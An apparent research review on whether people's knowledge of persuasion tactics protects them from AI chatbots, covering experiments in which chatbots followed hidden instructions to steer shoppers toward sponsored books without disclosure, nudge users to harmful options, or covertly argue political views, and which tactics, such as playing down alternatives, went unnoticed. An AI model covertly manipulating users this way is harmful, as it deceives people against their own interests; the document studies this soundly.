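Boissin and colleagues told 955 people that they were talking either to an AI or to an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100 and belief in other dubious claims by 5, with no significant difference between the labels. The "expert" label didn't specify a human, and only 45% of those who saw it clearly wrote about their partner as one. 21% suspected an AI, but excluding them didn't change the result. Boissin and colleagues also found no significant difference in how participants used words that connect arguments, whereas Tomaino had found a difference in this sort of language.

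Ballot and colleagues expected the AI label to help, for much the same reasons as Tomaino, but found the opposite. People who thought they were talking to an AI lost about 7 points of confidence in their conspiracy theory, compared with about 13 for those who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. People also saw the AI as less neutral and as more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves. They didn't argue back significantly less with the AI and, if anything, argued slightly more.

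This experiment has weaknesses. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so those who remained may have been unusually trusting. The researchers also had the model rewrite its replies to sound human under both labels. This made the replies less polite, and people may not expect bluntness from an AI. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that persuasion by machines does not trigger people's defenses.

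Differences in how easily a motive comes to mind could explain much of the disagreement. An AI has no obvious motive for getting people to exercise in the evening. But Ballot and colleagues recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, who may easily think of a reason for a technology company's chatbot to defend it. A trainee social worker may seem to them to have less of an agenda. In a statistical analysis, the difference in perceived neutrality accounted for much of the human label's advantage.

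This explanation needs to be tested in an experiment that varies the topic and the label together. It also doesn't explain Boissin and colleagues' result very well, since people who believe other conspiracy theories might be just as suspicious of a chatbot. Ballot and colleagues point out that health is unusually personal and people may have grown warier of chatbots in the meantime.

People resist an AI more when they are given a reason to suspect its motives. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that describing a chatbot as politically biased made it less persuasive, and that the stronger version of the description lowered people's own ratings of its persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations. So the view is probably wrong if it means that people can't apply their persuasion knowledge to machines. It is more plausible as a claim about ordinary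 use, when someone asks a chatbot about pensions or exercise and has no particular reason to wonder who benefits from the answer.

### Knowing about AI and wanting to use it

If suspicion depends on having some idea of who built a chatbot and why, people who know little about AI should be less guarded with it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) can seem to support this. In seven studies, people with less AI literacy, meaning objective knowledge about AI, were generally more willing to use it. The pattern held in a comparison of 27 countries and among students deciding whether to use AI for their assignments. Most people expect the opposite, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

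Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. People who know little about AI are more likely to feel awe when it does something that seems to need a human quality, such as judging whether a joke is funny. People who know more can see how a program might do this by matching patterns. For tasks that didn't seem to need a distinctly human quality, the pattern reversed, and people who knew more about AI were more eager to use it.

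But being willing to use AI is different from being easily persuaded by it, and none of these studies had change of opinion as a main outcome. A student who gets a chatbot to write an essay on tax policy hasn't necessarily changed their mind about tax. Someone who avoids chatbots might still be easily persuaded by one when their bank's website gives them no other way to ask a question. The people in these studies who knew less about AI also tended to think it less capable and less ethical, and to fear it more, so they were critical of it in some ways.

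Willingness to use AI could still matter indirectly. Chatbots have more chances to influence the opinions of people who use them more, and someone in awe of a chatbot may be slower to question it.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* offers some more direct evidence about persuasion. It reports that people familiar with how AI models work are less susceptible to persuasion by them. One researcher suggested that knowing chatbots make mistakes may help. But that is different from knowing that a persuader has a motive. Someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes might check every figure in a chatbot's pension advice, find them all correct, and never ask why it recommended only one provider.

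## The view that the skill protects little against anyone

On a third view, persuasion knowledge gives people little protection against anyone, human or machine. People who hold the other two views agree that it works against human persuaders but disagree about whether it also works against machines. Yet people who know why companies make commercials still buy what they see in them, and some fraud victims knew a lot about fraud. If the skill gives little protection, it matters much less whether people can apply it to chatbots.

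Supporting this view requires evidence that people who know more about persuasion tactics are persuaded about as much as people who know less. Showing that knowledgeable people still get persuaded isn't enough. A skill that halved the effect of every commercial would be well worth having, but people who had it would still sometimes buy things because of commercials.

### Children who know what advertising is for

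Children are useful for testing this view because their knowledge of advertising, which researchers call advertising literacy, varies so much. Many Western countries teach it in schools on the assumption that it protects children.

Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg tested that assumption in *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?*, using a 2007 survey of 296 Dutch children aged 8 to 12. They estimated how much advertising each child saw from how often the child watched six programs with many commercials around them. They also asked how often the children had wanted toys, food, computer games and other products after seeing them advertised. Finally, the children watched short clips and said whether each was a commercial. For each commercial, they said whether it was meant to make them buy the product (selling intent) and whether it was meant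 to make them like it (persuasive intent).

Children who saw more advertising wanted more of the advertised products, and exposure accounted for 10% of the variation in how much they wanted them. If advertising literacy protects children, this link should be weaker among those who have more of it. But the link was no weaker among children who were better at recognizing commercials or who understood selling intent. Among children who understood persuasive intent, it was weaker for those aged about 10 and over but stronger for younger children.

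Rozendaal and colleagues suggest that younger children who know more about advertising take in a commercial more easily but don't yet think critically about it. The result may also be a fluke, because it was the only reliable one among the ten combinations of exposure, age and knowledge that the researchers tested. The finding about recognition is also weak because the children averaged 5.5 out of 6 on that test, which left few poor recognizers to compare with the rest. A survey can't show what causes what, since children who badly want toys may seek out the programs that advertise them.

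Earlier studies had mixed results. Rozendaal and colleagues cite a 1974 study in which children who understood advertising's intent wanted advertised products less, and two later studies that found no relation. In their own survey, children whose parents talked to them more about advertising, for example by telling them it isn't always truthful, wanted advertised products slightly less.

If knowledge protected children, older children should also be harder to influence than younger ones. In *Implicit persuasion in interactive marketing*, Nairn cites a growing body of research in which older children were just as susceptible. But age is a rough measure of knowledge, and older children may also see more advertising that appeals to them.

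### Knowledge that people don't use

The usual explanation is that children have the knowledge but don't think of it while watching. *Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects* (2011) argues that modern advertising works mainly through feelings, so children watch it without thinking hard. A child laughing at a cartoon tiger has no particular reason to wonder who paid for the advertisement. Children are also still learning to control their attention and emotions, which makes it harder to use what they know. The paper proposes adding a defense that takes little effort, a general attitude toward advertising that can work even when a child isn't thinking about the message.

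Rozendaal's dissertation similarly found that raising children's advertising literacy is not enough and that they also need help using it, according to CcaM, a research center on children and media in Amsterdam.

Even calling the knowledge to mind may not be enough. In *Inhibitory control moderates the relation between advertising literacy activation and advertising susceptibility*, Hoek, Rozendaal and colleagues ran an experiment with 48 children aged 10 to 13. Activating the children's advertising literacy increased their implicit desire for the product, which was measured indirectly rather than by asking them. The effect reversed in children with strong inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse. The desire that children reported did not change. The sample was small, so the result is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that a person needs self-control as well as knowledge.

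The part of this explanation about self-control applies less to adults, who have more of it than children, but the part about attention still applies, as it did to Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers. Rozendaal and colleagues add that most adults will admit to giving in to advertising they have seen through, and that companies would hardly spend so much on it if it didn't work. The spending is weak evidence that knowledge protects people little, because advertising could still be profitable even if knowledge halved its effect.

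Some evidence also goes against the explanation. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* cites research suggesting that people can use persuasion knowledge automatically and without realizing it. If that is common, inattention would interfere less with their use of it.

This explanation is more pessimistic than the view that AI doesn't trigger the skill. Children seem not to use what they know about television commercials, even though the motive is obvious, so making a chatbot's motive obvious might help less than one would hope.

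### Thinking that only other people are fooled

Adults can also fail to use their knowledge because they don't think they need it. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, found this in three studies of advertisements that borrow an expert's authority. They taught students to tell real experts from bogus ones, such as a model who poses as a stockbroker. In the first study, the training made advertisements with bogus experts less persuasive and those with real experts more persuasive. In the second, the students also resisted advertisements they had not seen in training, and still did later, outside the laboratory.

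The third study tested whether people have to feel vulnerable themselves to resist. Some students only heard that people are easy to fool in this way. Others judged an advertisement with a bogus expert, then learned that if they had found it even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them. These students resisted most. Being told about the danger did much less, because students believed it applied only to other people.

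These results count against the strongest version of the view, since they show that training can protect people. They also give some reason to doubt that training only makes people distrustful, because trained students became more open to real experts. But the protection came from showing students that a tactic had just worked on them, and persuaders have no reason to do that. Someone who takes bad pension advice from a chatbot may not find out it was bad for twenty years, if ever.

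### A lower opinion is not a lost sale

*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, reports that most results show persuasion knowledge leads people to do more to cope with persuasion and to think less well of what marketers do, although the findings vary considerably. This does not necessarily mean the knowledge protects them, because what people think of a marketer is a different outcome from what they buy.

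Research on sponsored content shows the gap. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) pooled 61 papers that compared sponsored content with and without a disclosure, such as a blog note saying that the brand had supplied the product. The table gives the correlation between disclosure and people's responses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

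| Response | Correlation with disclosure | Reliably different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | 0.26 | Yes |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | 0.26 | Yes |
| Resistance, such as skepticism | 0.11 | Yes |
| Finding the source or message credible | −0.13 | Yes |
| Liking the brand | −0.11 | Yes |
| Intending to buy or otherwise favor the brand | −0.02 | No |

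Disclosure has the most effect on what people notice and understand, less on their opinion of the brand, and almost none on what they intend to do. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the result for intentions, since it comes from 137,601 people, compared with 5,550 for liking the brand. Even a change in intentions would not necessarily change what people buy.

People can think less of a brand and still buy it, because price, habit and what is on the shelf also affect their choice. And disclosure made people better at recognizing the brand later (a correlation of 0.29), so a shopper might remember the name of a face cream long after forgetting that someone was paid to praise it.

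Some of the lower opinion may also be a correction that people make when someone asks what they think of the brand. Eisend and colleagues describe a theory that when people realize a message was meant to persuade them, they adjust their answers to cancel its influence. Disclosures shown after the content lowered opinions of the brand much more than other disclosures did (−0.35 against −0.05), which would fit this theory, since the reminder comes just before the questions. People shopping a month later may get no reminder, and so may not make the correction.

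Resistance may still change behavior. The students in the flossing study reported doing very different things depending on which sponsor they saw. Eisend and colleagues had to leave intentions out of their statistical model of how disclosure works, partly because they found no data on how resistance relates to intentions. So it is unclear whether people who resist more also buy less.

The same meta-analysis is a reason to be cautious about the research on children. Disclosure lowered adults' opinion of the brand (−0.13) but not that of children and teenagers (0.07, from only eight results). It also helped adults recognize advertising far more than it helped the younger group. Adults may therefore benefit more from what they know than the Dutch survey suggests.

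Researchers differ on how much the skill achieves. Eisend and Tarrahi (2022), in *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, write that developing persuasion knowledge leads to better decisions and adds to consumers' well-being. But their paper examines what shapes that knowledge, so this claim is more a premise than a finding. Isaac and Calder are more reserved in their review of thirty years of research. They credit the field with demonstrating effects that apply to traditional advertising, but they think it still needs theories to explain them. They suggest theories that separate quick, automatic thinking from slower, deliberate thinking. Until there is a good explanation of when persuasion knowledge works against commercials, predictions about chatbots will be partly guesswork.

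### Avoidance outside the laboratory

Defenders of the skill can reply that experiments miss its most useful effect, which is helping people avoid persuasion attempts. Someone who recognizes a sales call usually hangs up. Participants in experiments, however, have agreed to read the message or hold the conversation, so researchers mostly measure how people cope after giving up their easiest defense.

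*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes several ways people avoid persuasion. They leave the room during commercials, change the channel, fast-forward or stop paying attention. Eye-tracking research found that people browsing the web avoid looking at banner advertisements. Some shoppers cross the street to avoid a salesperson, or stay out of the part of the shop where one is walking around. The review also quotes a researcher's remark that attitude change is strikingly rare in daily life. If messages persuade people in laboratories but seldom outside them, avoidance could be part of the reason.

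But not all avoidance comes from persuasion knowledge, since many people leave the room because they want a cup of tea. Television viewers avoid informative commercials more often than emotional and entertaining ones, which looks more like boredom than vigilance. They therefore keep watching the emotional and entertaining commercials, which their persuasion knowledge seems to protect them against least.

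Avoidance protects the opinions people already have, including wrong ones, so it can also keep them from hearing messages they would do well to hear. In one study, smokers paid more attention to a message that smoking was harmless than to one about its risks, while non-smokers did the opposite. People with stronger opinions are especially likely to choose articles that agree with them.

### Walking away from a chatbot

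A chatbot is in one respect easier to escape than a salesperson, since closing a window takes a second and hurts nobody's feelings. This should help people avoid chatbots they never asked for, such as a shopping site's pop-up sales agent or a political campaign's chatbot. Experiments that pay people to talk to a persuasive AI may therefore overstate how much such chatbots would persuade people in everyday life, where many would never start the conversation.

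Persuasion is harder to avoid when it comes from an assistant that someone has chosen to consult, because the person wants the answer. A shopper can avoid the sales assistant and still look at the coats, and a viewer can skip commercials because they are separate from the program. Someone who closes a chatbot loses its help along with the persuasion, since its recommendation may be in the same sentence as the facts the user asked for.

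The habit of ignoring ads may not carry over well to chatbots either. People can ignore a banner because they know what banners look like and where they appear, but a chatbot's reply has no visually distinct part that they can learn to skip.

People can still avoid some persuasion. They can decide never to ask a chatbot what to buy, or use it to list the options and ask someone else for advice on choosing. But they have to adopt such rules in advance or notice the steering as it happens. They may also stop using the wrong chatbot. If people avoid disagreement, they are more likely to leave a chatbot that criticizes their business plan than one that calls it brilliant.

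There seems to be little research on how often people stop using an assistant because they feel it is pushing them. How hard it is to leave probably matters a great deal. It is easy to hang up on a stranger who is selling mattresses, but much harder to give up an assistant over a suspicious mattress recommendation when it also handles one's email and tax return.

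## Do people notice when an AI is steering them?

A shopper has to notice that a chatbot is being pushy before they can argue with it or walk away for that reason. How often people notice helps to decide between the three views. If the skill of recognizing persuasion carries over to AI, people should catch a chatbot about as often as they catch a salesperson. If AI doesn't trigger the skill, they should mostly miss the chatbot's tactics. If the skill offers little protection against anyone, a chatbot should steer people who notice almost as far as people who don't.

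### An online bookshop with hidden sponsors

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) set up an online bookshop and asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose an e-book to receive. The 5,495 titles came from readers' lists of the best books since 2010 and cost $7.40 on average. One in five of the books on display was randomly chosen to be sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse for the reader than the others. Someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

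Each person used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top.
- **Placement:** a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and a neutral description of each.
- **Persuasion:** a chatbot with instructions to push the user strongly toward the sponsored book and never to reveal that it was doing so.
- **Labeled persuasion:** the same push, but the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books, and each of those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
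- **Concealed persuasion:** a chatbot with instructions to push in a way that would not arouse suspicion.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3 235B. No model was reliably better than another at getting people to choose a sponsored book. When the chatbots used persuasion, 68% of the people who talked to Claude Opus 4.5 chose one, compared with 48% for GPT-5.2, but each figure comes from only about 80 people.

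Afterward, the researchers asked everyone whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked the books they thought the shop had favored. The detection score is the share of those picks that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who reported no bias.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
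| Placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labeled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could be due to chance. Telling the model to persuade made a large difference. The result was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label, but that could also be due to chance.

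### How many people noticed

When the chatbot used unlabeled persuasion, 22.3% of people said they had noticed bias, but probably fewer had recognized that it was steering them. In the placement version, where the descriptions were neutral, 10.7% still reported bias, and most of the books they named were not sponsored. If a similar share of people would report bias in almost any shop, the persuasion itself alerted only about 12 people in 100. With concealed persuasion, people were not reliably more likely to report bias than in the placement version.

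The few people who noticed persuasion could usually tell what the chatbot was promoting. In the unlabeled version, 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Most people failed at detection, the first of the three steps, so they never wondered about a motive.

The true share of people who noticed the steering could be somewhat above or below 22.3%, because the question asked about bias. Everyone in the labeled version had read a warning and seen the labels, yet only 39.9% reported bias. Some of the others probably knew that the chatbot was promoting books but didn't think of that as bias. People in the unlabeled version may likewise have sensed a sales pitch and answered no. But the question may also have led some people to suspect bias they hadn't noticed before.

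### Playing down the alternatives

To find out how the chatbots had persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues listed eleven tactics and had three AI models look for them in every book description. They compared how often a chatbot used each tactic on the sponsored book and on the others. The table covers the most common tactics in the unlabeled version. The last column shows how much more likely people were to choose the sponsored book when a chatbot used the tactic as one-sidedly as possible than when it used the tactic equally on all the books.

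| Tactic | How the chatbot used it | Link with choosing the sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | 96 points more often on the sponsored book | None found |
| Tying the book to the reader's tastes | 65 points more often on the sponsored book | 12 points |
| Unverifiable claims of acclaim | 43 points more often on the sponsored book | None found |
| Citing popularity | 33 points more often on the sponsored book | None found |
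| Caveats and warnings | 55 points more often on the other books | 21 points |
| Flat, minimal description | 42 points more often on the other books | 19 points |

The two tactics with the strongest links both make the alternatives less appealing. Superlatives may have worked too, but the chatbots used them on nearly every sponsored book, so there were almost no conversations without them to compare. The links are only correlations. The models chose their tactics during the conversation, and a reader who was easy to steer may have had a different sort of conversation from the start. Outright lies were rare, and false praise was only 3 points more common for sponsored books.

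People who learned to recognize persuasion from praise and pressure are poorly prepared to notice when they are being steered by criticism of the alternatives. Praise and pressure are both about the product for sale, so a customer knows which remark to discount. When a shop assistant calls a coat gorgeous, the customer can ignore the remark and look at the coat. But if the assistant mentions that the other two coats tend to lose their shape, the customer would have to question a criticism of coats she has already put back on the rail. The criticism may also make the assistant seem more trustworthy, because people expect someone who only wants a sale to praise everything.

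A flat description is even harder to notice because it contains nothing to object to. A reader who sees one warm paragraph and four dull ones may well conclude that four of the books are dull. Readers could check by looking the books up elsewhere, but Salvi and colleagues had asked participants not to search the web for them. Real shoppers can read other people's reviews, so some of them would probably notice what these participants missed.

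This account of why people missed the tactic is plausible but untested, since the researchers don't report which tactics people noticed. The concealed version supports it slightly. When the models were told to avoid suspicion, they cut personal appeals by about half but kept most of their caveats, which were still 38 points more common on the other books. They also nearly stopped giving flat descriptions, partly because they had to write about the same amount on each book.

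### The most that noticing can have achieved

Only 22.3% of people in the unlabeled version noticed the steering, so noticing could have protected at most that share. Salvi and colleagues don't report what those people chose, but we can calculate the largest effect that noticing could have had.

If everyone who noticed had gone on to choose as if the chatbot were neutral, 26.8% of them would have taken a sponsored book, as in the placement version. About 71% of the people who didn't notice must then have taken one to give the overall figure of 61.2%. If nobody had noticed, the overall figure would presumably also have been about 71%, so noticing would have reduced it by about 10 percentage points and left more than three-quarters of the chatbot's effect in place. In the most extreme case, where everyone who noticed refused all sponsored books, the reduction would be about 18 points.

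This ceiling does not apply to resistance without detection, such as a habit of never taking a chatbot's first suggestion.

The same calculation suggests a less pessimistic reading of the labeled version than Salvi and colleagues give. They conclude that labels and upfront warnings are far from sufficient, perhaps because a label marks a product without showing the reader how the chatbot is arguing for it. But the label raised the share of people who noticed bias by only 17.6 percentage points, so even if noticing protected people completely, the share choosing a sponsored book would have fallen by only about 8 points. It actually fell by 5.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 12.6 to a rise of 1.1. The result therefore fits complete protection from noticing about as well as it fits none. Still, most people who got the label and warning reported no bias.

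### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

To test whether people change their minds after going along with a chatbot, Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a choice between keeping the book and taking $1. The book was kept by 37.6% of people with unlabeled persuasion, 30.3% with placement and 33.1% with search, and none of the differences among the five versions was reliable. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and repeated the offer. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions, by 3.2 with placement, and by a negligible 1.2 with search.

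Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots produced real conviction. But the drop is larger than it looks, because so few people had kept the book. With unlabeled persuasion, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept it changed their minds, or about one in six, while five switched the other way. Most people in every version preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, so they can't have been very attached to their choices. They also had little to regret, since the chatbot had steered them from one popular book to another. Someone who learned that a chatbot had steered them into an expensive pension might react more strongly.

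People who had seen the labels changed their minds as much as people who hadn't, which is odd if the first group already knew about the sponsorship. They may not have taken in the labels, or they may have been reacting to the explanation itself, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI.

### A hidden aim with and without familiar tactics

Familiar tactics may matter less than people suppose if playing down the alternatives works better than praise. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o and 233 participants in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Each participant made three imaginary decisions, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about personal problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful tracker, for example, was cheap to buy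 but needed a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated the options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

One chatbot had instructions to help the user. A second had a hidden aim of steering the user toward a particular harmful option. A third had the same hidden aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychological research, including charm, guilt trips and urgency. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

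| Chatbot | Purchases | Personal troubles |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The hidden aim had a large effect, and adding the list did not increase it. The exact size of the effect on purchases is uncertain, because the paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the helpful chatbot and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim.

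The result doesn't show that tactics are useless, because the chatbot without the list was still told to consider the user's personality and weaknesses and then choose a strategy. GPT-4o had also presumably learned about flattery from its training text. With only about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the list. But the result does suggest that a company wouldn't need any expertise in manipulation, because giving the model an aim would be enough.

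Some participants in Sabour and colleagues' study commented that they suspected a hidden motive, although the study didn't ask about it. Among those deciding on purchases, nobody suspected the helpful chatbot, 13.2% suspected the one with a hidden aim, and 28.9% suspected the one that also had the list of tactics. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. If it is real, the familiar tactics made the chatbot easier to spot without making it more effective, as one would expect if people's knowledge of tactics carries over to chatbots to some extent. For personal troubles, fewer than 10% suspected any of the chatbots.

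Even with the list, GPT-4o used urgency in only 3% of its replies about purchases and almost never in replies about personal troubles. Anyone watching for pressure such as "last one in stock" would have had little to notice.

### Whether unnoticed influence is stronger

In the bookshop, concealed persuasion was the weakest of the three kinds, even though people can't deliberately resist influence they haven't noticed. The models could avoid suspicion only by pushing less. Compared with the unlabeled version, concealment reduced persuasion's added effect over placement by about 60% and the increase in noticing by about two-thirds.

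Hiding the sponsorship seems to have had little effect. The models used nearly the same tactics with and without labels, so the versions differed mainly in whether people knew about the sponsorship, and the unlabeled version did only 5.7 points better.

A much longer experiment had a similar result. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it as an ordinary assistant for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone). It could argue at most once per conversation, in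 a sentence or two, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other users kept the unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Velez and colleagues found that one open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. When they treated one of their questions as a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, while hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which could be due to chance.

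Users of the hidden version were slightly more likely than users of the unmodified chatbot to say that the service was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The open conversation raised people's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them by 1.55 standard deviations. Hidden persuasion therefore had about a tenth of the effect of open persuasion and aroused about a twelfth of the suspicion, although the two suspicion ratings aren't strictly comparable because one was of a service and the other of a single chat.

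In both experiments, people noticed the persuasion more when the AI pushed harder, and they also changed their minds more. This counts against the idea that unnoticed influence is especially strong. Noticing was also not enough to prevent influence, since people in the open conversation were well aware of the persuasion and still changed their minds. They might have changed them even more if they had been unaware, but the experiment can't show that.

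### Why eight weeks did so little

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into two steps. People must first receive a message and then accept it. Velez and colleagues explain their result in the same terms and think their chatbot did badly at both steps.

Most people rarely received the message. The researchers had chosen basic income because it is relevant to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, and they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. Yet after five weeks, only a third of users had come across the topic. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the service, which raised the share to 60% by the end, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. It would have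 had even fewer chances to bring up many other political topics. Abortion, for example, came up in 0.04% of conversations.

Velez and colleagues estimate that people who heard the chatbot's hidden argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. Rarity doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because then they should have moved about as much as people who had the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those likely to give it few, but they were no more persuaded. The typical conversation with a hidden argument contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

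A weak model does not explain this result, because in a separate test, one conversation about basic income shifted views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. In a pilot study on the same service, researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions either to present social media positively or to give a balanced view. The positive version moved people by 0.17 standard deviations, and a smaller effect remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the subject and the measure were different, but hidden persuasion seems to have worked much better when people were discussing the topic.

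That probably explains most of the difference between this experiment and the bookshop. People came to the bookshop for a recommendation, got one that was entirely about the choice they were making, and chose on the spot. Few already had a strong preference. In the field experiment, people wanted help with something else, and the chatbot slipped in a sentence or two against a view most of them already held. Velez and colleagues conclude that effective, undetected persuasion may be difficult to achieve just by changing a chatbot's instructions. Their evidence supports this for politics, but less well for shopping, where concealed persuasion still raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 26.8% to 40.7%.

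### The gap between the laboratory and the world

Velez and colleagues note that experiments on persuasion have long found larger effects than appear in the real world. The psychologist Carl Hovland was already trying to reconcile the two kinds of result in 1959.

Chatbots far outdid expert persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which has made the contrast between laboratory results and real-world effects hard to ignore. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies have such a powerful tool, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026) is more cautious in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organization Forethought. Linch thinks AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals outside the laboratory, but adds that it is surprisingly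 difficult to know how persuasive current systems are.

The most popular explanation is that people's attention is hard to get. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part by comparison. According to Simon, Chen and colleagues estimate that an AI campaign costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The AI's side of the conversation costs almost nothing, so the saving would be far larger if reaching people were also free.

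Laboratory studies avoid this problem by paying people for their attention. An expert commenting for the Science Media Centre on experiments in which chatbots talked to voters pointed out that the participants were volunteers, that they knew they were in an experiment with a chatbot, and that nobody measured how they voted. Hackenburg and colleagues partly addressed the last objection by measuring real donations.

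One result from outside the laboratory seems to go the other way. Gülen (2025), in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade*, reports that researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where they changed more minds than comments by people did. This is weak evidence because it comes from a news article. The result also fits the explanation about attention, since members of that forum post their opinions for others to challenge.

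Tadepalli's argument from missing evidence is stronger for politics than for shopping because campaigns leave traces in polls, and journalists and rival parties look for them. A sale steered by a chatbot looks like any other sale, and fewer than a quarter of the bookshop's customers noticed anything to complain about.

Chatbots also have far more chances to steer people's shopping than their votes. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data showing that in late September 2026, about one in 10,000 American conversations with Claude included a request for a voting recommendation. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. The first figure is a share of conversations and the second is a share of people, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

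### Where advertising in chatbots stands

By April 2026, according to Salvi and colleagues, major companies were experimenting with sponsored content in AI services. OpenAI was testing advertisements in ChatGPT, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called them a "last resort". Google had been showing advertisements in its AI search summaries since 2024, and both companies had introduced tools for buying products through AI. The European Commission was still working on guidelines for transparent AI systems, and the US Federal Trade Commission was asking companies that offer AI companions about their advertising. None of this means that a company was telling its model to talk down rival products. An advertisement shown separately from the answer is closer to the placement version of the bookshop, which had little effect, whereas the more worrying results apply to promotion inside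 the answer.

### What would settle the question

The bookshop had no human sales assistant for comparison, so we can't tell whether people missed the steering because it came from an AI or would have missed it from anyone. To find out, researchers could give shoppers identical recommendations and tell some that a person wrote them and others that a chatbot did. If people noticed the steering much more often when they thought a person wrote the recommendations, that would support the view that AI doesn't trigger the skill. If they noticed equally often, the skill would seem to carry over to AI, but it might still be too weak to help with either.

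The experiment would also need an honest adviser, to show how often people suspect one that isn't steering them. The promoted product should sometimes be clearly worse than the others, with the shopper's own money at stake, and people should be free to look things up as they normally would. They should be able to report a suspicion during the conversation, before anyone asks them about bias.

People who notice that a chatbot is steering them may differ in other ways from people who don't. To test whether noticing itself protects people, researchers would have to choose some shoppers at random and show them, partway through the conversation, that the chatbot has been playing down the alternatives. If those shoppers then chose as if the chatbot had been neutral, the main problem would be getting people to notice. If they still chose the promoted product about as often as everyone else, that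 would favor the view that recognizing persuasion tactics protects people little against anyone.

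## Do warnings and training reduce an AI's influence?

Most people in the online bookshop didn't notice that a chatbot was steering them, so an obvious remedy is to tell them. Researchers have tried giving people a warning or a short course before the conversation, and using software to flag suspect replies during it. In most of these experiments people became harder to influence, at least for the rest of the session, but it is less clear that they got better at telling good advice from bad.

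### A warning before a political conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a plain warning in two studies with 3,208 Americans in all. Everyone gave an opinion on a political topic, talked to a chatbot for at least three exchanges, and gave their opinion again. The chatbot had instructions to change the person's mind, so it argued against their first answer, or in a randomly chosen direction if that answer was near the middle of the scale. In the first study, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with 1,992 people. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 topics with each of 1,216 people. One topic was whether the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties.

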